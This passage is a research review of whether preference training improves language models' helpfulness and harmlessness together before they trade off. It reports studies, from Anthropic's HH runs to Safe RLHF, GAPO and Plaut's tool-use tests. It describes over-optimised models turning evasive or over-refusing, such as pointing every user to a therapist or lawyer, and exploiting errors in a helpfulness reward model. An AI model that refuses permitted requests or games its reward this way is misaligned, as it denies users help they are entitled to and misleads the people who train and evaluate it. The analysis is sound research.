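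They then trained two small reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In the standard version of the experiment, which they call the raw reward, the language model's reward was a weighted average of the two scores:

$$R = w\,r_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{harm}}$$

They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that $w = 0.6$ worked best. Using that weight, they ran PPO with nine different KL penalties for 20,000 steps each, which they found was enough for training to converge.

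Wang and colleagues counted a reply as a win if it beat the starting model's median reply on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They judged this with a larger model trained on the same preference data, but never used that model's scores to train the language model.

If the two qualities were independent, the starting model itself would win 25% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because the two rewards were negatively correlated across its replies.

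This measure can go up even when one quality gets worse. Suppose 90% of a trained model's replies beat the helpfulness median but only 40% beat the harmlessness median. Then between 30% and 40% beat both medians, which is more than 25% even though the model has become less harmless.

With the raw reward, the share of wins fell among the models that had moved furthest from the start. The raw-reward models also usually lost on one of the two qualities. This looks a lot like a turn, but these models were probably not earning less of the reward they had trained on. Suppose that model 1 is the best possible under a penalty $\gamma_1$ and model 2 is the best possible under a weaker penalty $\gamma_2$. Write $R$ for a model's average reward and $K$ for its KL divergence. Because each model is the best under its own penalty,

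$$R_1 - \gamma_1 K_1 \ge R_2 - \gamma_1 K_2 \quad\text{and}\quad R_2 - \gamma_2 K_2 \ge R_1 - \gamma_2 K_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)(K_2 - K_1) \ge 0$, so model 2 has moved at least as far as model 1. The second inequality then gives $R_2 \ge R_1$. If training converged to the best model each time, the models with the fewest wins had at least as much reward as the others. The decline in wins must then have come from what was rewarded.

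Wang and colleagues found signs of two ways this could happen. A weighted average lets a very high score on one quality offset a poor score on the other, and the raw-reward models tended to score much higher on one quality than the other.

The reward models could also be wrong about which replies were good. At a KL divergence of about 14, a model trained on the raw harmlessness reward gave similar replies to different questions, often telling people to talk to a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Anthropic's over-optimised models did the same. Combining the two raw rewards made the problem worse. The language model reached a very high harmlessness score, then exploited errors in the helpfulness reward model to keep its helpfulness score high too.

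Wang and colleagues compared this with a transformed reward:

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_i$ is a reply's score on quality $i$, and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reply that is good enough. For helpfulness, $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is roughly the 75th percentile of scores for the starting model's replies.

The transformed reward flattens out once a reply is clearly better than the reference. For example, on a single quality, people might prefer one reply to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, training on the raw reward makes the second reply about ten times as likely relative to the first as it was in the starting model. Training on the transformed reward changes that ratio by a factor of only about 1.01. The model therefore gains little from raising a good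 score and much more from fixing a bad one.

The transformed reward produced more wins at every level of KL divergence, and the difference was largest where the raw reward had declined. The starting model, data and two reward models were the same in both cases. So the level to which the raw reward declined wasn't the limit of what that model could learn from those data, at least on this measure.

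Wang and colleagues also tested the starting model before any reinforcement learning. They generated up to 191 replies and selected the one with the highest combined reward. Selecting with the transformed reward again gave more wins on both helpfulness and harmlessness than selecting with the raw reward. The selected replies came from an unchanged model, so it could already write replies that were better on both counts than its usual ones.

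But unlike Anthropic, Wang and colleagues trained only on helpfulness prompts, because Bai and colleagues had found it difficult to balance these with harmlessness prompts. The model was therefore trained for harmlessness mostly on ordinary requests, where there is less need to choose between helping and avoiding harm.

The penalties were also about 70 to 200 times as strong as Anthropic's, so even the models that moved furthest may have stayed closer to their starting point than a typical Anthropic model did. The judge was trained on Anthropic's data, which favors evasive replies, so it may have rated evasive replies more highly too. A human grader might have found the decline at a different point.

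### Three rounds of training with separate rewards

The strongest evidence of large joint gains comes from successive versions of one model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples but had no preference training. They trained it in three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

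In each round, the current model wrote three to six replies to each prompt. Crowdworkers labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, checking for 14 categories of harm such as violence and privacy violations. They then ranked the replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the prompt set.

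These labels trained two models. A reward model scored helpfulness, and a cost model scored harm, with zero as the boundary between safe and harmful replies. Dai and colleagues then trained the language model to get as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit $c$:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le c$$

The algorithm trains on something close to $R - \lambda C$ and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which gives the model more reward for being harmless, and falls when the cost is below the limit, which makes helpfulness count for more. This adjustment removes most of the incentive to make a safe model's replies look even safer.

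Compared with Alpaca-7B, Beaver-v3 gained a lot on both scores:

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness (Elo) | Gain in harmlessness (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 364 | 238 |
| GPT-4 | 245 | 268 |

Based on the human scores, people would prefer Beaver-v3 to Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The share of replies that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

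Dai and colleagues do not describe joint gains giving way to a trade-off. The first two rounds mainly made the replies safer, and the third made them more helpful while keeping most of them harmless. They think harmlessness levelled off in the third round because the model was already safe enough that the algorithm maintained its safety instead of increasing it. They give the Elo scores of Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2 only in plots, so a small fall in score from one version to the next is still possible.

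It's also hard to know which change produced which gain. After the first round, Dai and colleagues lowered the cost limit from 0 to −3, a stricter standard, and added the new attack prompts. They also measured the KL penalty from the previous round's model, so each round could take the model further from Alpaca-7B. These changes make it less surprising that both scores kept rising. Anthropic's HH run, by contrast, used one reward and one set of prompts throughout.

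A curve over the steps of a single round would be more informative. Dai and colleagues plotted the average cost during the first round, but alongside $\lambda$ rather than helpfulness, so the plot can't show whether one score fell while the other was still rising.

### A trade-off that another method avoided

Dai and colleagues also used the reward and cost models from the first round to train with a fixed combination, $R - \nu C$, for seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. With $\nu$ at 0.5 or below, the models improved on helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness. At 5 or above, the reverse happened. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the gains were smaller than those from the adjustable $\lambda$.

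The model trained with an adjustable $\lambda$ did better than the best of the seven fixed-weight models, so at least part of the fixed-weight curve lay below the frontier.

GPT-4 judged this comparison, and its instructions for scoring harmlessness also rewarded helpfulness. It was told to give higher scores to replies that follow the user's instructions, and that a reply which is already safe should try to offer more helpful information. A bare refusal could therefore lose harmlessness points for being unhelpful, much as evasive replies did in Anthropic's December grading. This makes it easier for the helpfulness and harmlessness scores to rise together.

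The human safe/unsafe labels don't have this problem, and the fall in harmful replies is too large for a quirk in grading to explain. But Beaver-v3 may have learned some of the behaviours that human graders disliked in over-trained Anthropic models. When someone asked what the ideal murder weapon would be, it refused, recommended the local police department, and suggested mental health professionals and a crisis centre.

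*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of a trade-off that depends on the method. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in several ways. Their own method, GAPO, finds the small change to the model that would most increase each score, then combines the two changes into an update that should raise both. In theory, it continues until no small change can improve both scores at once.

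They used two datasets. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the finished models scored as follows:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.75 | 5.25 | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.44 | −5.02 | 51.3% |
| Harmlessness only | −2.53 | 13.07 | 99.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 7.62 | 5.70 | 75.8% |
| GAPO | 12.56 | 9.82 | 89.5% |

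Training for helpfulness or harmlessness alone made the other much worse, but GAPO improved both from the same starting point. It also produced a more helpful model than training for helpfulness alone did. The helpfulness-only model therefore can't have been at the most helpful end of the frontier, where a model would have the highest attainable helpfulness score.

That last result didn't hold on the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness-only training scored 9.52 for helpfulness and GAPO scored 7.48. GAPO still improved on the starting model, raising helpfulness from 2.33 to 7.48 and harmlessness from 1.78 to 7.92.

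Safe RLHF did worse in these tests than with the Beaver models. On PKU-SafeRLHF it raised helpfulness from 2.33 to 5.02 but barely changed harmlessness. Li and colleagues argue that it is less stable than ordinary preference training and often produces replies that are harmless but unhelpful. They have an interest in promoting their own method, but the difference is a reason not to assume that the Beaver results would carry over to other models.

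All of these scores are for finished models. A model that ends up better on both qualities may have improved steadily, or its harmlessness may have peaked and then fallen during training.

### A trade-off in models that use tools

The main contrary result is Plaut's, in which models fell along a line where the safer ones were less helpful. The points on that line are models trained with different recipes, not snapshots taken during training.

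The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 (14B). Their developers had already given all four some safety training. Plaut tested them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model uses tools such as email or medical records. A second language model simulates the tools, and a third gives the result separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

Most of the requests are legitimate, and the danger comes from how the model carries them out. In one task, someone asks to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't say by how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 guessed a dose and changed the patient's record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the correct dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

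To build the training data, Plaut ran 27 models on every task and paired better attempts with worse ones. He trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, using three random splits. He used two scoring models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, and always tested a trained model with the scorer that had not scored its training data.

DPO has a setting, $\beta$, that controls how closely the trained model stays to its starting point. Averaging Plaut's published scores over the four models and both scoring models, for the runs with the looser setting of $\beta = 0.05$, gives:

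| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both at once | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Safety training raised safety by about one point and lowered helpfulness by about three quarters of a point. Training on both at once had a similar but slightly smaller effect. These averages show no sign of a phase in which both improved in the runs that made the models much safer.

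Plaut also asked how much of the gain from safety training survives later helpfulness training. He measured this as

$$\frac{\text{Safety}(S \text{ then } H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

where $S$ is safety training and $H$ is helpfulness training. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training undid none of the gain, and 0 means that it undid all of it. The average was 0.84 for both values of $\beta$ that he tried. The reverse didn't hold, since safety training removed nearly all the effect of earlier helpfulness training.

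The 84% figure may not show that models can keep their safety while becoming more helpful, because helpfulness training had very little effect here. On its own, it left average helpfulness almost unchanged. After safety training, it raised helpfulness by only 0.14 points, and safety fell by 0.15. Plaut doubts that his helpfulness training was simply ineffective, but he acknowledges that he hasn't ruled it out. If it was ineffective, the 84% figure is weak evidence of how well safety would survive stronger helpfulness training.

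Some individual models may have made small joint gains. Helpfulness training raised both of NeMo's scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and Qwen 2.5 improved slightly on both. But the safety gains came almost entirely from one of the two scoring models. The other, GPT-5 mini, gave NeMo no higher a safety score after training and gave Qwen 2.5 a slightly lower one. Differences this small could easily be noise.

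### Why did training on both goals fail?

The failure of joint training is the most interesting of Plaut's results because much better behaviour was clearly possible on these tasks. GPT-5.1, one of the models whose attempts went into the training data, scored about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.4 for safety. A model could often score well on both just by looking up the missing information before acting. A model with 8 billion parameters seems capable of that, though a smaller model might do it less reliably.

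The amount of data is one possible explanation. The joint datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, while the single-goal datasets had between 10,151 and 13,380. Plaut partly compensated by training on the joint data three times, but he notes that this is no substitute for more examples.

The way he chose the joint pairs may matter even more. He averaged each attempt's safety and helpfulness scores, and kept a pair only if the two averages were at least 2 points apart. Since no average can exceed 3, the worse attempt in every pair must average 1 or less. That rules out the attempts that best illustrate the trade-off:

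- A total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5.
- An unsafe attempt that completes the task typically scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5 or 2.

An attempt that was only safe or only helpful could not normally appear as the worse one in a pair. The joint data could therefore include many examples in which a good attempt beats a bad one, but almost none in which an attempt that is both safe and helpful beats one that is only safe or only helpful. The second kind of comparison would most directly teach a model to avoid the trade-off.

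This doesn't fully explain the result, since it's not obvious why such data would make the models so much less helpful. But it makes the failure of joint training weaker evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness can improve only at each other's expense. Repeating the joint training with a smaller required gap would be a good test, because the data would then include refusals and unsafe successes as the worse attempts.

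### Does the starting point explain the difference?

The studies disagree less if we take into account where each model started and what the researchers compared.

| Study | Starting model | Evidence | Did both improve? | Was there a turn or trade-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH run | No preference training | Snapshots | Yes | Harmlessness Elo fell late |
| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuned on preferred replies | Sweep over KL penalty | More replies won on both with the transformed reward | Fewer wins at high KL with the raw reward |
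| Dai and colleagues | Instruction-tuned only | Three versions | Yes, by a lot | None reported between versions |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Finished runs | Yes, with GAPO | Yes, when training for one goal |
| Plaut | Safety-trained by developers | Sweep over training recipes | No clear case | Yes, across recipes |

The clearest joint gains appeared in models with little or no earlier preference training. Plaut's models had already been through their developers' safety training, which may have produced the easy joint gains before he began. His runs would then show only the later trade-off. This would fit the idea that training can improve both qualities until it reaches a frontier, where improving one worsens the other.

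But his starting models averaged only 1.35 out of 3 for safety on these tasks. Their earlier training, which was probably aimed mostly at refusing harmful requests in conversation, had left a lot of room for improvement in using tools safely. They also had some room to become more helpful, since stronger models scored higher. Plaut's training therefore probably missed some joint gains that were still available.

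The studies also differ in their models, tasks, training methods and judges, so the starting point is only one of several possible explanations. To test it, researchers could apply one method to the same model before and after its developers' preference training, and score snapshots of both runs for helpfulness and harmlessness. If earlier training uses up the room to improve both, the two scores should rise together for a shorter time in the second run, or not at all.

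## Why can training raise both scores at first?

A pre-trained model has learned only to continue text. When someone types a question, it may answer, add more questions, or imitate a quarrel from an internet forum. The quarrel would be unhelpful and offensive, so a model that learns to write like a polite, competent assistant should improve on both scores.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues found that SL-CAI ranked above the pre-trained model on both scores after learning only to imitate examples, so the pre-trained model must have had room to improve on both. A helpful-only model trained with reinforcement learning wrote those examples, though, so SL-CAI benefited from that training indirectly.

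Some faults of a pre-trained model lower only one score. If it answers a request for bomb-making instructions with nonsense, it is unhelpful but harmless. Once it learns to write clear instructions, it becomes more helpful but also more dangerous. General competence alone therefore can't explain why both scores rise, because the model also has to learn which requests to refuse.

### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

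An invented example shows why the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones matters for both the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses any request above a threshold. Suspicion scores are normally distributed within each group, with the same spread but a higher mean for harmful requests.

| Distance between the means | Threshold | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused |
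|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | Midway | 69% | 69% |
| 2 standard deviations | Midway | 84% | 84% |
| 2 standard deviations | Half a standard deviation lower | 69% | 93% |

Moving the means apart improves both figures. Lowering the threshold then makes the model refuse more harmful requests, but it also produces more false refusals. **Better discrimination helps both scores, while moving the threshold trades one for the other.**

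Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, has a measure for each of these. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes them as the sensitivity $d'$, which is the distance between the two groups in units of their spread, and the criterion $c$, which is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and a higher $c$ means fewer refusals, then

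$$\text{harmless answered} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2} + c\right), \qquad \text{harmful refused} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

Both figures rise only if $d'$ grows by more than twice the distance the threshold moves. A model can therefore become stricter or more lenient during training and still improve on both if its discrimination improves enough.

If it doesn't, one figure falls even though the model has become better at telling the cases apart. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether AI agents know when not to act, and found that $d'$ rose from 1.37 for GPT-5.4 to 1.78 for GPT-5.5. But $c$ also rose, from 0.13 to 0.47, which made the newer model more inclined to act. By the formulas, GPT-5.5 acted in about 91% of the cases where it should have, up from 79% for GPT-5.4, but held back in only about 66% of the cases where it should have, down from 71%. These are two versions of a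 commercial product, not snapshots of one training run, and holding back isn't quite the same as refusing a harmful request. Still, the results show that a trade-off can appear while discrimination is improving.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured $d'$ and $c$ for refusals by 13 models. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation. Setting aside the variation due to other factors, the choice of model accounted for 91% of the remaining variation in $d'$, while the type of system prompt accounted for 8%.

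System prompts had more effect on the threshold. Every model refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing rather than answering, and average $c$ fell from 0.55 under the answering prompts to 0.30 under the refusing ones. For a model with a typical $d'$ of 2.35, this change would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 73% to 81% and lower answers to harmless ones from about 96% to 93%. More detailed instructions also increased refusals without reliably improving discrimination.

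So it's easier to make a model more cautious than to make it better at recognizing which requests need caution. But Gupta and Tanwisuth compared finished models, which differ in size and many other ways besides preference training, and they tested the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each. Their results fit the idea that training improves discrimination, but they don't show it improving during a training run.

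### How quickly could a model learn the difference?

Some of the April 2022 results suggest that a rough distinction between the two kinds of request is easy to learn. Bai and colleagues measured how far each prompt's activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads the prompt) lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts. They then tested whether this distance could identify red-teaming prompts.

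The measure was AUROC, which is the chance that a random red-teaming prompt gets a higher score than a random helpfulness prompt. Guessing would give 0.5. The best layer of the 52-billion-parameter model reached about 0.85 with no red-teaming prompts as examples, and 0.94 with ten. Even a 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86 with ten examples.

In the threshold example, the AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $d'$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.85 therefore corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.5, and 0.94 to about 2.2. With the threshold midway between the means, the share of requests handled correctly would rise from 77% to 86% for both kinds of request.

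HH runs train on far more than ten red-teaming prompts, so the models could plausibly get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones early on. But people trying to provoke a model may write differently from people who want help with an essay, so the method could be detecting the style of an attack. A model that relied on style would still mishandle a dangerous request written in an ordinary tone. The information also has to affect what the model writes, which this test didn't measure.

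### Can one reward teach both lessons?

A language model will learn to treat the two kinds of request differently only if its reward distinguishes between them. In the April paper, Bai and colleagues tested this by training preference models on 11 mixtures of 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%.

In the earlier results, preference models trained on only one quality scored well below chance on the other. This is more informative than a score at chance, because it shows that the model can tell the replies apart but ranks them in the wrong order. If a model chose the wrong reply 70% of the time, reversing its choices would make it right 70% of the time. It may detect which reply complies more fully with a dangerous request, and wrongly score that reply higher.

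Such a model, then, mainly lacks a way to detect when to reverse the ranking. Bai and colleagues suggest that preference models trained on a mixture may first classify the conversation and then score the reply accordingly. Their accuracy curves fit this idea. For larger models, average accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness rose steeply as soon as the data included some of each kind, then stayed fairly flat across the middle mixtures. For smaller models, accuracy changed more gradually and had a clearer peak, so the exact proportions mattered more.

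They also kept the data fixed and changed the weight $\lambda$ on harmlessness in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{help}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

In the threshold example, too, a model that separates the two groups well can be more cautious and still answer most harmless requests. When the means are one standard deviation apart, lowering a midway threshold by half a standard deviation reduces the share of harmless requests answered from 69% to 50%. When they are four apart, the same change reduces it only from 98% to 93%. Bai and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, but they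 didn't test this directly.

These results show that one reward can favour both good answers to ordinary requests and refusals of dangerous ones, which is necessary for both scores to rise in an HH run. They don't show that reinforcement learning will make the language model follow both preferences. They also compare models of different sizes rather than earlier and later snapshots of the same model.

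### Do the two goals compete inside a reward model?

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Eshaan Tanwar and Pepa Atanasova looked for the conflict inside much smaller models. They trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, or both. They started from six versions of the open models GPT-2 and SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each combination of model and data with three random seeds.

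Their scores on XSTest are particularly relevant here. XSTest contains some requests that a model should refuse and others that only sound dangerous. The reward models had to give the higher score to the right reply:

| Training data | Correct when the model should refuse | Correct when the model should answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52% |
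| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75% |

Reward models trained on one goal preferred the same kind of reply almost every time, so they did very well on one half of the test and very badly on the other. Their average scores were close to chance. Models trained on both goals were much better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The formulas above give a $d'$ of about 0.2 for helpfulness training, 0.6 for harmlessness training and 1.4 for both. We wouldn't expect such a large increase if combined training had only found a compromise between the two single-goal models.

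Tanwar and Atanasova put more emphasis on the costs of combining the goals, which appear across their wider set of tests. They traced these costs to individual neurons, the units whose activations make up a model's internal calculations. For each specialist, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. About 50% of the neurons selected for at least one specialist were selected for both, compared with 30% when neurons were chosen at random in the same proportions from each layer.

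They next switched off different groups of neurons in the reward models trained on both goals:

| Neurons switched off | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons matter for both goals, but they might affect each goal differently. To check, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activations of these neurons from each specialist into the combined model. They scored a test +1 if the two specialists' activations changed the combined model's accuracy on it in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither changed it.

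On the harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for randomly chosen ones, so the two specialists tended to push the combined model in opposite directions. On the helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, which is much weaker evidence of conflict. The shared neurons seem to support both goals, but the goals also seem to interfere with each other in those neurons, at least on requests where harm is the issue.

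It's unclear how much of this would carry over to a model with 52 billion parameters. Among the SmolLM2 models, combining the goals reduced accuracy less as model size increased. The combined model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was about 6 points below the average of the two specialists at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million, and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. This agrees with what Bai and colleagues found when they changed the weights. But among the GPT-2 models, the largest lost the most accuracy, though its results also varied a lot between seeds.

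### Why reward rises with the square root of KL

There is also a more general reason to expect quick gains at the start of reinforcement learning. In all their April runs, Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the preference model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If this relation holds exactly and the score has risen one point at a divergence of 4, it will have risen two points at 16 and three at 36.

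They explain it by looking at small changes to the starting model. Suppose that training moves the model by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in some direction. The reward then changes by about $a\varepsilon$, where $a$ is its slope in that direction. KL divergence behaves differently. It is zero at the starting model and can't be negative, so the starting model is at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero and the divergence grows with the square of the distance. Therefore

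$$\Delta r \approx a\varepsilon, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx b\varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta r \approx \frac{a}{\sqrt{b}}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The argument holds only if $a$ is not zero. This is a reasonable assumption because nobody had optimised the starting model for this reward, so there is no reason to expect it to start at a maximum.

At the starting model, the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards each have a direction in which they rise fastest. We represent these directions with two arrows, $g_{\text{help}}$ and $g_{\text{harm}}$, where a longer arrow means a steeper rise and $g_{\text{harm}}$ points towards greater harmlessness. Unless the arrows point in exactly opposite directions, some small change to the model raises both rewards. The arrows are unlikely to be exactly opposed in a model that nobody has trained for either reward.

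An HH run that maximises the sum of the two rewards doesn't look for such a change, but it will often find one. A small step in the direction of the sum changes the helpfulness reward at a rate of

$$g_{\text{help}} \cdot (g_{\text{help}} + g_{\text{harm}})$$

If both arrows have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, they conflict quite a lot, but the step still raises each reward at a rate of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If the harmlessness arrow is three times as long, helpfulness changes at a rate of $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so it falls from the first step, even though a different step would have raised both rewards. Joint gains are therefore available at the start under quite weak assumptions, but whether a run makes them depends on the relative lengths of the arrows.

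The square-root relation isn't direct evidence of joint gains, however. Bai and colleagues plotted it for the preference model's overall score, which can rise steadily while either helpfulness or harmlessness gets worse.

### Does the early phase select old behaviour or teach new skills?

Bai and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning teaches the model new skills or just makes it more likely to give the better responses it could already write, a question they call "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". They suggest that the second effect might correspond to the stretch of training where the square-root relation holds.

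One reason to take the suggestion seriously is that pure selection produces almost the same curve. Suppose that we generate $N$ replies from an unchanged model and keep the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this procedure from the original model is about

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

If scores are normally distributed, the best of 4 replies is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, at a divergence of 0.64, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above, at a divergence of 1.84. Going from 4 to 16 replies therefore multiplies the gain by 1.72, close to the 1.70 by which the square root of the divergence grows.

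The selection experiment by Wang and colleagues showed that choosing among a model's replies can improve both helpfulness and harmlessness without teaching the model any new skill, provided that it sometimes writes good replies of both kinds. Training could therefore raise both scores for a long time mostly by making good replies more common.

But the shape of the curve is weak evidence that this is what happened, because the argument from small changes applies whether we'd describe the change as selection or as learning. The size of the divergence doesn't distinguish the two either. Most people would say that a model lacks a skill if it writes the right kind of reply once in a million attempts, yet making it write that kind every time requires a divergence of only $\log(10^6) \approx 13.8$. Divergences in Anthropic's runs could go well beyond that while staying below 100.

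Bai and colleagues also guessed that the relation might be an upper limit on how much reward a model can gain for a given divergence. Later theory supports this under certain conditions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives such a limit for any algorithm when very high rewards are rare enough among the starting model's replies. If they are more common, the limit is higher and can grow in direct proportion to the divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a square-root limit on the gain in true reward and cites 2022 experiments that found square-root growth for both reinforcement learning and choosing the best of $N$ replies.

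These limits don't by themselves imply a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. If they apply to each score separately, both limits rise as the model moves away from its starting point. They restrict how quickly the scores can improve but don't require either to fall.

### How the starting model affects the length of the joint phase

The argument from small changes assumes that earlier training has not already optimised the starting model for the reward. If an earlier stage used a similar reward, the model may start close to a peak, where the slope is shallow and little remains to gain.

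This suggests that a pre-trained model should have the longest joint phase. An instruction-tuned model should come next, because it can already respond to requests but may have had little training in which ones to refuse. A model that has been through its developer's safety training should have the shortest joint phase, as long as that training covered the behaviour that the new run rewards. Plaut's models, which showed no clear joint phase, probably didn't meet this condition.

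The supervised stage of *Constitutional AI* had a similar effect. Bai and colleagues used it partly to shorten the reinforcement learning that followed. It moved some of the joint improvement into a stage that their training curves for the later runs don't cover. It still left room for further improvement, since the runs that started from SL-CAI ended up significantly more harmless than SL-CAI itself.

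A model that starts out better can still have about as much to gain. When Bai and colleagues trained models of different sizes against the same preference models, the curves of reward against the square root of KL were roughly parallel, so models that started with higher scores gained about as much for a given change as lower-scoring ones. Being larger had made them better without moving them closer to a peak, but earlier preference training might well move a model closer to one.

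The threshold example shows how much the starting point could affect what researchers see. Suppose two runs both end with the harmful and harmless groups two standard deviations apart and a threshold midway between them. A run that starts with the groups 1 standard deviation apart goes from handling 69% of each kind of request correctly to 84%, while one that starts at 1.8 goes from 82% to 84%. The second run's joint phase is so small that noisy comparisons could easily miss it. Researchers therefore can't tell much about where the frontier is from the length of a joint phase unless they also know how far from the frontier the run began.

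## Why do the gains part later?

Training can optimize the same reward throughout and still raise harmlessness at first and lower it later. The model may have reached a limit on what it can do, but errors in the reward, or the way the reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness, can produce the same pattern.

### Running into a limit

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain how training on one objective can raise another and then lower it. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They study tasks in which an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. For any way of behaving, we can list how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If $\eta$ is this list and $R$ lists the reward for each action in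 each state, the average total reward is

$$J = \eta \cdot R$$

The lists that an agent can achieve form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Suppose training starts inside it and always moves in the direction that raises the reward fastest. It travels in a straight line until it hits a face. It can't pass through, so it continues along the face in whichever direction still raises the reward fastest, and turns again at each new face.

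A second objective, such as harmlessness, must rise along the first straight stretch if its direction of fastest increase is less than 90 degrees from the reward's. After the run hits a face and turns, harmlessness may keep rising or start to fall, even though the reward function hasn't changed. A fall is more likely when the two directions are further apart.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random tasks with up to 512 states. They gave each environment a random true reward, then created a series of proxies by mixing it with another random reward. They optimised each proxy at different strengths, rather than taking snapshots from one run. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That percentage depends on which mixtures they chose, so we can't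 use it to estimate how often the same pattern would occur in language models.

### The weights matter too

A small example shows how a limit can produce joint gains followed by a trade-off. Suppose that helpfulness $x$ and harmlessness $y$ can't be negative, that $x + y$ can't exceed 10, and that a model starts at (2, 2). We train it on the reward $2x + y$, which counts helpfulness double.

| Point in the run | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward |
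|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Reaches the limit | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The reward rises fastest when helpfulness gains two points for each point of harmlessness, so both improve until the model reaches the limit at (6, 4). The model then moves along the limit to (10, 0), losing a point of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness it gains. This still raises the reward because helpfulness counts double.

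If we train the same model on $x + y$ instead, it goes straight to (5, 5) and stops. This point is on the frontier, but there is no trade-off phase because trading one score for the other would not raise the reward. Whether a trade-off phase occurs therefore depends on the weights in the reward as well as on the limit. A run whose scores never diverge could still have reached the frontier, with no room left to improve both.

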